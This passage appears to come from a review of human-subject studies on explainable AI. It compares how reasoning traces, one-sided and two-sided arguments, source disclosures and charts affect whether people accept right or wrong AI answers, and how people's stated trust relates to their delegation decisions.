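| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
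|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

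False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Participants who saw the one-sided argument accepted 58 wrong answers and 74 right ones, so their false trust was 58 / 132, or 43.9%. Those who saw only the answer accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers but rejected many more right ones, so their false trust was higher, at 47.3%.

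In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest with no explanation, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They also describe traces as persuasive but not informative, but people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. In this sample, traces helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as the two-sided arguments did.

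Participants who saw the two-sided arguments accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). It is less clear whether two-sided arguments were better than no explanation. The two-sided group made more correct judgements overall than the group with no explanation (p = 0.032), but a simpler analysis put the difference at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. For wrong answers alone, the two groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.156).

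Arguments for and against an answer could also make people doubt answers they would otherwise have judged correctly. In one published example, the model answered a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer cited no actual error, only mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 61.5% of the model's answers correctly with the two-sided arguments and 80% with no explanation. They seldom said this, so the comparison is only suggestive.

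### Explanations that disclose a weakness

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. They produced two answers to each of 30 questions, one that drew on relevant passages and one that either covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. Crowd workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing explanations of both.

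The explanations were of three kinds: a list of supporting passages, links from individual statements to passages, or a note on how much of the topic the answer covered. If an answer had a weakness, the explanation disclosed it, for example by stating that the answer couldn't be traced to any source document.

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one 27 times with links to individual statements, 23 times with lists of passages and 19 times with notes on coverage. The rest of the improvement must have come from comparisons where they had first expressed no preference.

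These figures are less secure than 300 comparisons might suggest, because only 21 people took part and the six who completed every set of questions made 180 of the comparisons. The paper reports no significance test. The study also had no group that judged the same pair twice without seeing explanations, so some people may have changed their minds just because they looked again.

The experiment also doesn't show that people can use an explanation to discover a fault, because these explanations identified the fault for them. That may be why the explanations helped, since workers couldn't tell from a fluent answer whether it had come from documents or from the model's memory. For the one-sided argument in their study, by contrast, Palod and colleagues instructed a model to explain why an answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

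These experiments support the claim that explanations can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones if the explanations contain reliable evidence about errors or make people consider that the output might be wrong. They contradict the broader claim that explanations help in general. A procedure for using explanations can also help, as the AAR/AI experiment showed. Without such help, people may follow an explanation too closely, as some of Hamid and colleagues' participants seem to have done when they predicted the game agent's moves.

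### Stated trust and delegated decisions

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, compared people's stated trust with their willingness to let an AI system decide. They asked 360 people in the United States and Britain to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants first practised on five mushrooms, seeing the AI's estimates and charts of the features behind those estimates. They then chose one of five statements, from "I distrust the model" to "I trust the model".

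Participants then saw 20 new mushrooms, this time without the AI's opinion. For each one, they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to the AI. A correct decision earned 15 points, and an incorrect one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other. The researchers told participants that their score would affect their pay.

Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although 88.8% of them knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. They were wrong in 44.8% of the decisions they made themselves, while the AI was wrong in 19.7% of those they delegated. If those error rates were the same in both penalty groups, participants with the smaller penalty earned an average of about 10 points per delegated decision and about 4 per decision they made themselves. Those with the larger penalty earned about 7 points per delegated decision and lost about 3 per decision they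 made themselves. The size of the penalty did not significantly affect how often people delegated. By the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that stated trust and trust shown in decisions are fundamentally different. Their results show that people can express some trust in a system and still seldom delegate to it. But they don't report whether participants who expressed more trust beforehand delegated more often. If the most trusting participants had delegated twice as often as the least trusting, their statements would have been useful predictors even with an average delegation rate of 35%. How often people delegated was related to the trust they expressed afterwards, but this relationship accounted for only about 1% of the remaining variation.

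An earlier paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), described two online experiments and a think-aloud study. People's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict how well they made decisions with the AI's help. Similarly, the intensive-care clinicians rated the sepsis system as more useful when it included a chart, but didn't agree with it measurably more often.

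Hunsicker and colleagues found stronger evidence that stated trust matches behaviour. The more participants said they trusted the algorithm, the closer their ratings were to its outputs. Trust correlated with the distance between rating and output at −0.49 when the output was accurate and −0.57 when it was wrong. Participants reported their trust just after rating each applicant, so they had a particular output in mind. The mushroom participants stated a general attitude and then made 20 decisions without seeing the AI's output for any of them.

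But researchers who rely only on trust ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts kept people closer to wrong outputs but left their stated trust in those outputs practically unchanged (r = −0.01). In Pesenti and colleagues' experiments, the order of the mistakes slightly changed how far people agreed with the model but not how much they said they trusted it.

People's ratings of an output they have just seen moderately predict how they used it, but their general trust in a system is a much less certain guide to what they will delegate to it.

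### What the numbers leave out

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues didn't report asking participants why they made 65% of the decisions themselves. Some may have overestimated their own ability, while others may have wanted to learn about mushrooms or felt worse about losing points through the AI's mistake than through their own. A designer would need to know which reasons applied, because showing people that the AI makes fewer errors would help the overconfident but might not influence someone enjoying the task.

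Hunsicker and colleagues couldn't determine why their charts made people follow wrong ratings more closely. They suggest that participants may have taken the mere presence of a chart as a sign that the system was trustworthy, or that the charts gave them a false sense of understanding. A think-aloud might help separate these possibilities, because the researchers could hear whether participants compared the chart with the CV and what they thought of a fluent English speaker losing points for English.

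The researchers also suspect that the algorithm's number acted as an anchor, drawing participants' own ratings towards it. Participants might not notice or mention this influence, like the passers-by who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. An experiment that varied the number would provide better evidence than participants' own accounts.

Łajewska and Balog asked workers to give reasons after every choice, and the comments help explain why workers often failed to prefer the better answer. Some favoured weaker answers because they were clearer or gave practical examples. Others ignored missing sources when a question was a matter of opinion. On a question about the best Marvel film, one worker commented, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions."

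Another worker objected that an answer's broader view wasn't necessarily helpful, because the question was specifically about meat dishes. The researchers had treated wide coverage as a mark of quality, so they would have counted a preference for the narrower answer as a mistake, but the comment suggests that it could have been reasonable. Such comments can reveal problems with the researchers' standard as well as the participant's judgement.

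The paper quotes these comments but gives no count of how many people made each point, so the comments can't show how much of the result each reason explains. Workers also had to justify their first choice before they saw the explanations, which may have influenced their second choice.
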